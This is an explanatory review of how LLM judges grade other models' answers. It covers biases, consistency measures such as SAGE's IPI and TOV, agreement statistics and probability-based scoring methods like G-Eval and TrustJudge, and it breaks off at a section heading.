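# Making LLM judges more trustworthy without extra training or human labels

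## How a language model grades another model's answers

LLM-as-a-judge means using a large language model (LLM), a program trained to predict the next piece of text, to grade another model's answers. The grading model, called the judge, reads a question and one or more answers, then returns a score or picks a winner. Researchers use judges to rank chatbots, train new models and choose the best of several draft answers. However, the grades can shift when someone swaps the order of the answers, changes the scale or rewords the instructions. Retraining the judge or collecting human verdicts can help, but both take time and money, and a growing number of methods avoid both.

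### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose a user asks, "What causes the tides?" and two chatbots reply. Answer A reads, "The Moon's gravity and, to a lesser extent, the Sun's." Answer B reads, "The Moon's gravity raises two bulges in the oceans, and most coasts pass through both each day."

A judge can give each answer a *single score* or make a *pairwise comparison*. For a single score, it receives the question and one answer and returns a number on a fixed scale, grading each answer in a separate call. For a pairwise comparison, it receives the question and both answers and returns A, B or a tie. The best-known prompts for both formats come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The pairwise prompt contains an instruction to judge impartially, some qualities to weigh (such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth), the question,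 the two answers, and a request for a short explanation followed by the verdict in a fixed format. The single-score prompt is nearly the same, with a rating from 1 to 10 in place of the verdict.

The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly, from 15 for six answers to 190 for twenty, whereas single scores need only one call per answer. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss subtle differences between two answers and are likely to change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Some designs combine the formats by asking the judge to score two answers in one prompt.

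In a pairwise comparison, the judge can declare a tie, and many researchers also record one when the verdict changes with the order of the answers. When the judge scores each answer separately, two answers tie if they get the same score, which happens often on a short scale. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found ties in 67% of comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

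### From probabilities to a printed verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When the judge reaches the place where the score belongs, it therefore has a probability for "3", another for "4", and so on. These are the *verdict probabilities*. For the two answers about tides, on a scale from 1 to 5, they might look like this:

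| | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Most probable score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Answer B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.2 |

A judge usually prints only the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, and the other probabilities are discarded. Here greedy decoding gives both answers a 4, so they tie. The mean, which weights each score by its probability, puts B ahead. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares these two methods in detail. Pairwise verdicts lose information in the same way. A judge might assign probabilities of 0.40 to B, 0.35 to a tie and 0.25 to A, but print only B, which hides how close the verdict was. If the prompt asks for an explanation first, the probabilities also depend on the particular explanation the judge wrote.

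The alternative to greedy decoding is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities. *Temperature* controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the chance that answer A gets a 4 rises from 60% to 78%, and as the temperature approaches 0, the chance of drawing the most probable token approaches 100%.

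Given the probabilities in the table above, one random draw per answer at temperature 1 would put B ahead 45% of the time, A ahead 13% of the time, and the two level 42% of the time. Real judges' verdicts also vary between runs. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites repeat tests in which judges returned the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

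### Why judges replaced much human grading

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2023, is a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Most have no answer key. Older automatic metrics count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, but this is little use when two good answers may share few words. People can grade such answers, but they are slow. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that graduate-level researchers took 10.4 minutes per comparison when both answers came from the same capable model. The paper's test has 650 questions with 15 such pairs each, so judging every pair once by hand would take about 1,700 hours.

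LLM judges became respectable after a comparison with 58 human graders, mostly graduate students. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with the humans on 85% of verdicts, while the humans agreed with one another on 81%. Both figures exclude ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, which removes about a third of the votes between GPT-4 and the humans. When these are counted as ties, agreement falls to 66% for GPT-4 and 63% among the humans, compared with 33% for random verdicts. So GPT-4 matched the human graders, but they often disagreed with one another.

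Researchers adopted LLM judges quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. Judges appeared in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. By then, the share with human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked a judge against human evaluation. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in human evaluation among papers on long-form text, from about 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025.

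Benchmarks are still the most visible use of LLM judges. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, has 5,000 conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each criterion, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Safety testing also relies on judges. Anthropic has used Petri, an open-source set of alignment tests, on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model simulates scenarios for the model under test, and a judge scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour.

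Judges also supply rewards for training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a set-up in which the judge returns true or false for each criterion in a rubric. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total positive weight, so an answer that meets criteria worth 5 and 2 points but misses one worth 3 gets 0.7. The training algorithm samples eight answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

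When Zhang and colleagues had one judge, GPT-OSS-20B, rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, its accuracy, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models, fell in all four settings they checked. Yet models trained with the 0-to-10 ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, most likely because finer ratings produced fewer ties, though the gain was less than 0.02 in six of those seven. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that optimisation can amplify even small systematic errors in scoring, so a judge's bias also matters more when its scores are used for training.

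Finally, a judge can choose among sampled answers, a procedure called best-of-N. The system generates several answers to one question and shows the user the one the judge ranks highest. The judge must detect small differences between answers to the same question, and it can do this poorly even when its scores look good overall. In Landesberg's test on 5,000 prompts with four answers each, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing by them captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones.

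### Four biases

*Position bias* is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two answers about business etiquette in Japan, in both orders. Both times, GPT-4 picked the first answer and described it as more detailed, even though the prompt included an instruction to avoid position bias.

*Verbosity bias* is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing. In another example, the researchers took an answer about molecular biology that listed two processes and added reworded copies of both items to the top of the list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 chose the padded answer over the original, while GPT-4 identified the repetition.

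*Style bias* is a judge's tendency to favour an answer for its tone, formatting or polish over its content. A judge might prefer a confident answer with neat headings that attributes the tides to the wind over a plain one that attributes them to the Moon. LLMBar, a benchmark for judges, includes a set of similar pairs, in which one answer is correct and the other is wrong but superficially appealing.

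*Self-preference bias*, which Zheng and colleagues call self-enhancement bias, is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a higher win rate than human graders did. The researchers did not consider this proof because they had limited data, GPT-3.5 showed no such tendency, and it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

### Consistency, accuracy and Cohen's kappa

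*Consistency* is how far a judge's verdicts agree with one another across repeats, orders, scales and sets of answers. *Accuracy* is how far they agree with the correct verdict or, where no correct verdict exists, with a human one. A judge can be consistent without being accurate. One question in Zheng and colleagues' paper is about a man who buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 judged two answers, one giving the total as $115 and the other as $295. It chose $295 as correct and justified this with the sum 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. The true total is $280, which GPT-4 found when the researchers asked it the question on its own. A judge that repeated this mistake on every run and in both orders would still be perfectly consistent.

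Norman and colleagues describe the extreme case of a judge that always picks the first answer. It gives the same verdict on every repeat but is as biased as a judge can be. Inconsistency is more informative. If a judge picks A in one order and B in the other, at least one verdict is wrong, and we can tell this without an answer key. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats correctness and consistency as separate components of reliability, measuring accuracy and kappa in one experiment and position flips in another.

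The simplest measure of accuracy is *raw agreement*, the share of items on which judge and reference give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two graders will sometimes agree by luck, and will do so often if one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the share of items on which the two graders would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows three invented judges, each compared with a human on 100 pairs without ties.

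| | Both say A | Both say B | Judge A, human B | Judge B, human A | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced verdicts | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Lopsided verdicts | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 68% | 0.38 |
| Judge always says A | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 0.00 |

In the second row, the judge and the human each pick A 80% of the time. By chance, they would both pick A on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both pick B on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for a total chance agreement of 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. The third judge's verdicts don't depend on the answers, yet its raw agreement is still 80%.

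Correcting for chance also lowers measured agreement between human graders. When Mei and colleagues trained people to code research papers, raw agreement on yes-or-no questions was 81%, but kappa, the corrected figure, was 0.51.

Some published gaps between raw agreement and kappa need careful reading, however. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement for every judge. Their best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.511. With two equally common verdicts, 84.9% would give a kappa of about 0.70, so chance alone probably does not explain the gap. Their raw figure excludes ties but their kappa appears to include them, which would account for much of the rest of the gap. The first two rows of the table also show that balanced labels lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues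 write that they raise it.

### What "without training or human labels" means

A *training-free* method leaves the judge's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, unchanged. It may reword the prompt, change the scale, swap the order of the answers, call the judge many times, read its probabilities or combine several judges. The definition excludes fine-tuned judges such as JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus, which *FairJudge* (2026) surveys. It also excludes the method in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), which works with probabilities but trains a judge to reproduce the spread of human ratings, and so needs labels as well.

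A *label-free* method runs without human or reference verdicts. It can use human-written criteria, because a criterion is not a verdict on any answer. For example, a judge can apply the rubrics that physicians wrote for HealthBench to an answer no physician has seen. The method can't use a human answer key, but the judge can write its own. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each of ten maths problems before grading answers to it, the number of times it accepted a wrong answer fell from 14 out of 20 to 3.

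It is harder to say whether their experiment with worked examples used human labels. GPT-4 wrote the sample verdicts in the prompt, but the researchers chose which ones were good. Tuning a prompt raises the same problem, because someone who tries ten prompts and keeps the one that best matches human verdicts has used labels, even if the winning prompt contains none.

Even when a method runs without human labels, researchers nearly always use labels once to test it. The method in *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) runs "without requiring additional training or human annotations", but the researchers tested its accuracy against reference scores and verdicts that people had reviewed. Feng and colleagues measure consistency without human annotation, then check their measures against benchmarks with human labels. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading on HealthBench with doctors' grading,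 as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A team that adopts a label-free method is therefore often trusting that someone else's labelled test applies to its own task.

A "label-free" method adds no human labels of its own, but the judge model it uses has usually already learned from them. Developers commonly train chat models on human preferences, and Zheng and colleagues offer this as the explanation for why the models agree with human graders.

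### The competing views

Feng and colleagues argue that a judge's contradictions, which can be measured without an answer key, are a good guide to its quality. Researchers who use the probabilities a judge assigns to each possible verdict think these often give a better verdict than the one it prints. For pairwise comparisons, Wang and colleagues propose adding the probabilities from both orders of the answers, so that a preference for one position largely cancels out. Supporters of fixed rubrics attribute unreliable grades to vague instructions and inconsistent presentation, and would standardize both before asking for a grade. Supporters of panels expect different models to make different mistakes, and some treat disagreement between judges as a warning that a verdict is risky. The main opposing view is that expert ratings remain the standard and that some will be needed however much the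 judge improves. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues this most firmly, for safety and mental health.

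## The case for testing a judge by its own consistency

Feng and colleagues base their test of judges on two requirements from rational choice theory, the study of what makes a set of preferences coherent. First, a judge should prefer the same answer when someone swaps the order of two answers, so if it chose the first before the swap, it should choose the second afterward. Second, its preferences over a whole set of answers should form a ranking, possibly with ties, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C.

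Correct verdicts would meet both requirements, so a judge that fails either one has made at least one mistake. But a judge can meet both and still be wrong, for example by always preferring the longer answer or by calling every pair a tie.

The argument also assumes that a correct ranking exists. The swap requirement is hard to dispute, because the order in which the answers appear doesn't affect their quality. The ranking requirement is more doubtful, especially for ties. Suppose A is slightly clearer than B, and B is slightly clearer than C, with each gap too small to matter. A judge might reasonably call A and B a tie, and B and C a tie, but still prefer A to C because that gap is larger. Under the ranking requirement, this counts as a contradiction.

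### How SAGE works

Feng and colleagues released their test, SAGE (Self-Assessing Gauge for Evaluators), in December 2025. Its 650 questions come from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score answers, and from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each question has six answers in an easy set and six in a hard set.

In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B. This resembles ranking chatbots. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, which is closer to what a judge faces in best-of-N selection or training. To check that the hard set was harder, the researchers had a separate scoring model rate all the answers, and its scores varied less within the hard set. People also took 42% longer per comparison on the hard set.

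The judge compares each of the 15 pairs of answers in both orders and writes an explanation before each verdict, which gives 30 verdicts per question and 19,500 per set. Feng and colleagues report that a run costs under $7 with a model priced at $0.15 per million input tokens. The average prompt in the hard set has 1,911 tokens, so the prompts alone cost about $5.60. At $2.50 per million tokens, they would cost about $93. The researchers estimate that human grading would cost about $82,000 and would take one person, reading around the clock, 100 days.

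### IPI and TOV in a small example

*Intra-pair instability* (IPI) is the share of answer pairs for which the judge's preferred answer changes when the two answers swap places. Switching from answer A to either answer B or a tie counts as a change.

*Total order violation* (TOV) is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the judge's comparisons to form a consistent ranking. The two orders of a pair count as separate verdicts.

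Take an invented judge that compares four answers, which makes six pairs and twelve verdicts:

| Pair | Winner in the first order | Winner after the swap | Stable? | Changes needed for the ranking A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | Yes | 0 |
| B and C | B | B | Yes | 0 |
| A and C | C | C | Yes | 2 |
| A and D | A | A | Yes | 0 |
| B and D | B | D | No | 1 |
| C and D | C | Tie | No | 1 |

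Two of the six pairs are unstable, so IPI is 2/6, or 0.33. The ranking A, B, C, D requires four changes, and no other ranking requires fewer, so TOV is 4. Two of those changes come from the unstable pairs. The other two come from a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, in both orders. The loop doesn't affect IPI because all three of its verdicts are stable.

The example also shows how the two measures depend on each other. In any ranking, the result for a pair is the same whichever answer comes first. An unstable pair has two verdicts that disagree, so at least one of them must change. No verdict belongs to more than one pair, so these changes add up, and TOV is at least as large as the number of unstable pairs. With 15 pairs per question, this gives:

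TOV ≥ 15 × IPI

The inequality holds for each question and therefore also for the averages over all 650.

### What SAGE found

Feng and colleagues tested 13 models at their default temperatures. The fourth column below is the part of TOV that order instability guarantees.

| Judge | IPI, easy set | IPI, hard set | 15 × IPI, hard set | TOV, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 3.75 | 4.08 |
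| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.087 | 0.269 | 4.04 | 4.35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.098 | 0.331 | 4.97 | 5.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.126 | 0.388 | 5.82 | 6.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.115 | 0.396 | 5.94 | 6.36 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.162 | 0.413 | 6.20 | 6.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.133 | 0.415 | 6.23 | 6.57 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 6.54 | 6.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 | 0.467 | 7.01 | 7.45 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.279 | 0.464 | 6.96 | 7.69 |
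| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.160 | 0.460 | 6.90 | 7.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.502 | 7.53 | 7.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 8.60 | 8.87 |

The average IPI rises from 0.15 on the easy set to 0.41 on the hard set. A judge that always picked the first answer would have an IPI of 1. A judge that chose between the two answers at random would have an IPI of 0.5, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B were no more stable than that on the hard set.

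The paper's abstract describes Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 as inconsistent in "nearly a quarter of difficult cases". That fits Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has an IPI of 0.250, but GPT-5-Chat's is 0.436. GPT-5-Chat's instability also varies widely by type of question, from 0.29 in maths to 0.57 in following precise instructions.

TOV is mostly a second measurement of order instability, although Feng and colleagues present IPI as a local measure and TOV as a global one. The last two columns are nearly the same. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, order instability guarantees a TOV of at least 3.75, which is 92% of the actual 4.079. The share ranges from 89% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 98% for GPT-5-Chat, and on the easy set it is at least 94% for every judge. It is therefore little extra evidence that TOV ranks judges in almost the same order as IPI.

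The judges' preferences could still contain many loops. When a judge picks A in one order and B in the other, ranking the two answers takes one change whichever goes on top. An unstable pair can therefore hide a loop that would add to TOV if the pair were stable. Researchers have to settle on one verdict per pair before they can measure loops properly.

TOV is more useful as a lower bound on mistakes. If a correct ranking exists, a judge with a TOV of 4.079 got at least that many of its 30 verdicts wrong on average, or about 14%. The true number could be much higher. Feng and colleagues also found that judges with lower IPI and TOV tend to make fewer errors on labelled benchmarks.

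The scores change little between runs. Over ten runs each of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B, the standard deviation was under 0.003 for IPI and under 0.04 for TOV. These figures reflect the judge's randomness but not the choice of questions, so a small gap between two models might still disappear on a different question set.

The two Gemini 2.5 models may have done best because a Gemini model wrote the hard answers. When the researchers rebuilt the hard set with answers from Qwen3-235B, their judge's IPI fell only from 0.388 to 0.386. That judge was apparently Qwen3-4B, whose figures in the table match the original ones. Judging answers from its own family therefore seems to have given it no advantage, but the check doesn't show whether the Gemini models had one.

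SAGE also compares two judging formats. The judge scored each answer separately, twice, and the researchers checked whether the answer with the higher average also won the pairwise comparison. For GPT-5-Chat, which did best, the two formats agreed on 78% of pairs in the easy set and 42% in the hard set, compared with 69% and 33% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tied scores may explain part of the drop, since similar answers often get the same score.

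### Repeating the same comparison

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. IPI does not separate this randomness from position bias. Feng and colleagues had a judge compare 800 pairs 20 times each, and found that a single verdict matched the judge's most common verdict for that pair about 97% of the time. At that rate, randomness alone would make about 6% of pairs unstable. If other judges are similar, most of the instability in the hard set comes from the order of the answers.

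Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, studied repetition on its own. They gave three small judges, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, 55 questions with five answers apiece. The judge had to name the best answer, and the researchers repeated each request 100 times, changing only the random seed. They summarized the results with McDonald's omega, a reliability coefficient from psychology. When the errors in different runs are independent, it is:

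ω = (Σλᵢ)² / ((Σλᵢ)² + Σθᵢ)

Here λᵢ is how closely run i follows the judgement all the runs share, and θᵢ is the variance of that run's own noise. An omega of 1 means no noise, and psychologists often treat 0.7 as the lowest acceptable value.

At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 and reached 0.7 in only 12 of 36 settings. At temperature 0, it was exactly 1 for every judge. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness" and warn against mistaking it for reliability. A judge that only narrowly favours B still returns B on every run at this setting, which makes a close call look certain. A test based on repeated runs therefore needs to use a temperature above 0 or examine the judge's probabilities directly.

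The omega values are hard to interpret. If all 100 runs are equally good, the formula reduces to ω = 100r / (1 + 99r), where r is the correlation between any two runs. An omega of 0.7 then corresponds to a correlation of only 0.02. Verdicts would be almost unrelated from one run to the next, which is implausible at a temperature of 0.25. A more likely explanation is that omega suits numerical scores, whereas these verdicts were letters from A to E with no natural order. The share of repeats that agree is a cruder measure but easier to understand.

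Omega also varied with the type of question. It was lower on SQuAD, a reading test, than on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, for every judge at every temperature above 0. On a typical SQuAD question all five answers were correct and the judge had no way to declare a tie, so it could switch between equally good answers, which is inconsistent but harmless.

### Changing the layout and the wording

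A sound judge should also ignore changes that don't affect an answer's quality, such as extra blank lines. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software from the research organization RAND that automates such tests. A language model rewrites each answer in several ways, a second model checks the rewrites, and a person can review them before the judge grades them. The grade should stay the same if a rewrite only changes the spacing or indentation, paraphrases the answer, or makes it longer or shorter with the same content. It should change after a label flip, which turns a good answer into a bad one or the reverse. The software also submits identical copies of an answer to see whether the grade varies.

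In March 2026, Dev and colleagues reported results for four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows the four judges' average results on three benchmarks. On FORTRESS and HarmBench, a judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer is harmful, and on PERSUADE it scores a school essay from 1 to 6.

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
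| Identical copies | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| New layout (three tests) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Label flip | 50% | 63% | Not run |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disturb judges more than changes in wording, which is true on HarmBench and PERSUADE but not on FORTRESS, where paraphrasing did more damage. More importantly, the percentages measure agreement with an expected grade, not with the judge's own grade for the original answer. A judge that gives every version of an essay the same wrong score is perfectly consistent but fails all the tests.

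The identical copies provide a baseline, assuming the researchers scored them in the same way. On PERSUADE, the judges matched the expected score for only 38% of identical copies, so the new layouts did no clear harm. On HarmBench, the drop from 68% to between 50% and 62% suggests that the new layouts had an effect. But most tests used only about ten answers, so a single verdict could change a judge's result by about ten percentage points.

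Comparing each grade with the judge's own grade for the original would remove the need for labels in most of these tests and separate consistency from accuracy. For the label flip, someone would still have to know which grade is correct. Harder material also needed human review. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, the software had to insert violations into long transcripts, and reviewers edited 14 of the 16. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 there, caught 69% of the violations, compared with 88% for each of the other judges.

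The wording of the judge's own instructions can matter too. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested this with a method from educational testing. Item response theory separates the ability of a student from the difficulty of an exam question. Here the quality of an answer takes the place of the student's ability, and the prompt takes the place of the exam question. The chance that answer j gets a score of at least k under prompt p is:

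P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

The estimated quality θ_j is the same under every prompt. The threshold β_pk is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of scoring k or more, and α_p is how sharply the prompt separates better answers from worse ones. Choi and colleagues fitted this model to scores from four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms.

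They then calculated two measures, neither of which needs human labels. The first is prompt consistency, C_V. For each prompt, they grouped the answers by score and calculated how much estimated quality varied within the groups. C_V is that figure's standard deviation across the four prompts divided by its mean, and they accepted values up to 0.10. The second is marginal reliability, ρ, the share of the variation in estimated quality that doesn't come from uncertainty in the estimates. They accepted values of 0.70 or more.

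None of the seven judges passed on every criterion. GPT-4o met both thresholds on 6 of the 14 criteria for text, such as fluency and helpfulness, while Qwen3-30B didn't meet both on any of them. When the judges graded images, ρ was always at least 0.80, but C_V was never below 0.16. This suggests that the judges were sensitive to the prompt rather than generally unable to tell the images apart.

Both measures have limits. If a reworded prompt raised every score by one point, C_V would still be 0 because the groups would stay the same. ρ depends on the rating scale. For every judge, it was between 0.34 and 0.53 on whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, a yes-or-no question. On three other criteria for the same chats, lengthening the scale from three points to five raised ρ to at least 0.90. θ_j is quality as scored by the judge, so if the judge rewards length, θ_j partly measures length.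 *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes related models, called many-facet Rasch models, which researchers have used to check whether LLMs grade student work too severely or inconsistently.

### Newer judges

Answer order affects the LLM judges of late 2026 much less than it affected earlier ones. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the answers to 439 questions and also sent each original prompt twice. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when the prompt was repeated from the share that changed after a swap. The difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. It was between 1 and 6 for five models from 2026 (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

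The subtraction matters most for noisy judges. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 15% of its verdicts after a swap, but it also changed 9% when the order stayed the same. The subtraction can slightly understate position bias, because a random change sometimes cancels one that the swap caused.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. Six of them repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on these questions. Yet swapping the order of the answers changed between 8% and 24% of verdicts beyond chance, an inconsistency that a repeat test alone would not have detected.

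Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ran a larger swap test on 4,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. Expressed as IPI, their results were 0.11 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.17 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.22 for GPT-6 Luna. Settings differed between models, and GPT-6 Luna ran with reasoning turned off, so the order may not reflect the models' ability. The pairs resemble SAGE's easy set more than its hard one, because different chatbots wrote the two answers in each pair and Han and Kim left out pairs without a clear winner.

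Instability is higher when the judgement is more subjective. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare chatbot answers that contained advertising. On average, 31% of their verdicts failed to reverse properly after a swap, and even the best judge failed on 24%. In *mimeo* (2026), a study of AI instructions drawn from experts' public work, Claude Opus 5 gave matching verdicts in both orders on 54% to 88% of pairs, depending on the experiment and the question. *mimeo* also notes that the IPI expected by chance depends on how often a judge declares a tie. A judge that chose at random between A, B and a tie would have an IPI of 0.67, but one that nearly always declared a tie would score close to 0.

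IPI leaves out the direction of the errors, which is also worth recording because a consistent preference for one position is easier to correct than scattered errors. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 order-dependent comparisons of summaries for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model picked whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such comparisons and a much weaker preference for the second position.

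All these scores depend on how close the answers are in quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used 29 pairs of strong answers, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, because obvious differences would have made the judges look more consistent. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that close pairs like these account for most of the measured inconsistency but often matter least for ranking systems. If two chatbots are nearly equal, putting them in the wrong order is a small mistake.

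This is a good reason not to reject a judge for a poor score on SAGE's hard set if it will be used to rank chatbots. The hard set is more relevant to best-of-N selection and training, where one model writes all the answers and most pairs are close in quality. For an even more relevant test, a team can run the same swaps on answers from its own model.

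## The case for reading scores from the judge's probabilities

In the tides example, the judge gave both answers the same printed score, although its verdict probabilities favoured one. Supporters of probability-based scoring want scores to reflect such differences.

Wang and colleagues give an example in the appendix to *TrustJudge*. A judge scored a chatbot's travel blog post about Hawaii from 1 to 5. After it wrote an explanation, its probabilities were 0.622 for a score of 3 and 0.378 for a score of 4, with almost nothing left for the other scores. Greedy decoding prints a 3. The mean is:

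0.622 × 3 + 0.378 × 4 = 3.38

### From G-Eval to TrustJudge

The idea became popular with G-Eval, a method that Liu, Iter and colleagues introduced in 2023. The judge reads the criteria, follows a list of evaluation steps and fills in a form with a score. G-Eval then multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results. Liu and colleagues objected to printed scores because one number, such as 3 on a five-point scale, tended to dominate, and because judges usually printed whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many answers tied.

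GPT-4's interface did not return probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues had it score each answer 20 times and used the frequency of each score instead. This works for any judge that doesn't return probabilities, but it costs more than reading them directly. GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings of summaries, higher than earlier methods achieved.

In 2025, Wang, Zhang and Choi tested the mean against greedy decoding more widely. Their opening example has two answers that both get a 5 under greedy decoding but have means of 3.84 and 3.31. They found the mean did better for single scores, pairwise comparisons and rankings of lists. Methods that also marked down risky answers often improved results further.

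They also found that asking for an explanation before the verdict can make the probabilities less useful. Once the explanation supports a particular score, the judge may put nearly all the probability on that score, making the mean almost the same as the printed number. In the Hawaii example the probabilities stayed spread out despite the explanation, but a team that plans to use the mean should check whether its own judge's probabilities typically do too.

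A different team, led by Yidong Wang, presented TrustJudge at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. TrustJudge uses probabilities mainly to reduce contradictions between a judge's own verdicts, whereas the earlier papers used them to make judges agree better with people. In *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about lost information, but their solution is to train the judge to match the distribution of human ratings.

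### How TrustJudge calculates a score

TrustJudge also has a method for pairwise comparisons, which combines the probabilities from both orders. For single scores, it has four steps:

1. Ask the judge for a score on a finer scale, usually 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 5.
2. Read the probability of each possible score and normalise these probabilities so that they sum to one.
3. Calculate the mean.
4. Convert the mean back to the original scale.

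Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.50 to a score of 80, 0.30 to 85 and 0.10 to 90. The remaining 0.10 goes to words that aren't scores. Dividing the three probabilities by their total of 0.90 gives 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, and the mean score is 82.8. Converting this from a scale of 1 to 100 to a scale of 1 to 5 gives 1 + (82.8 − 1) × 4/99, or 4.30.

The version of G-Eval that Wang and colleagues used for comparison skips the normalisation, so it would give 74.5 before any conversion, lower than every score the judge considered. Normalisation prevents this, but it matters only when a noticeable share of the probability goes to other tokens. In the Hawaii example, that share was less than one in a million.

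### What counts as a conflict

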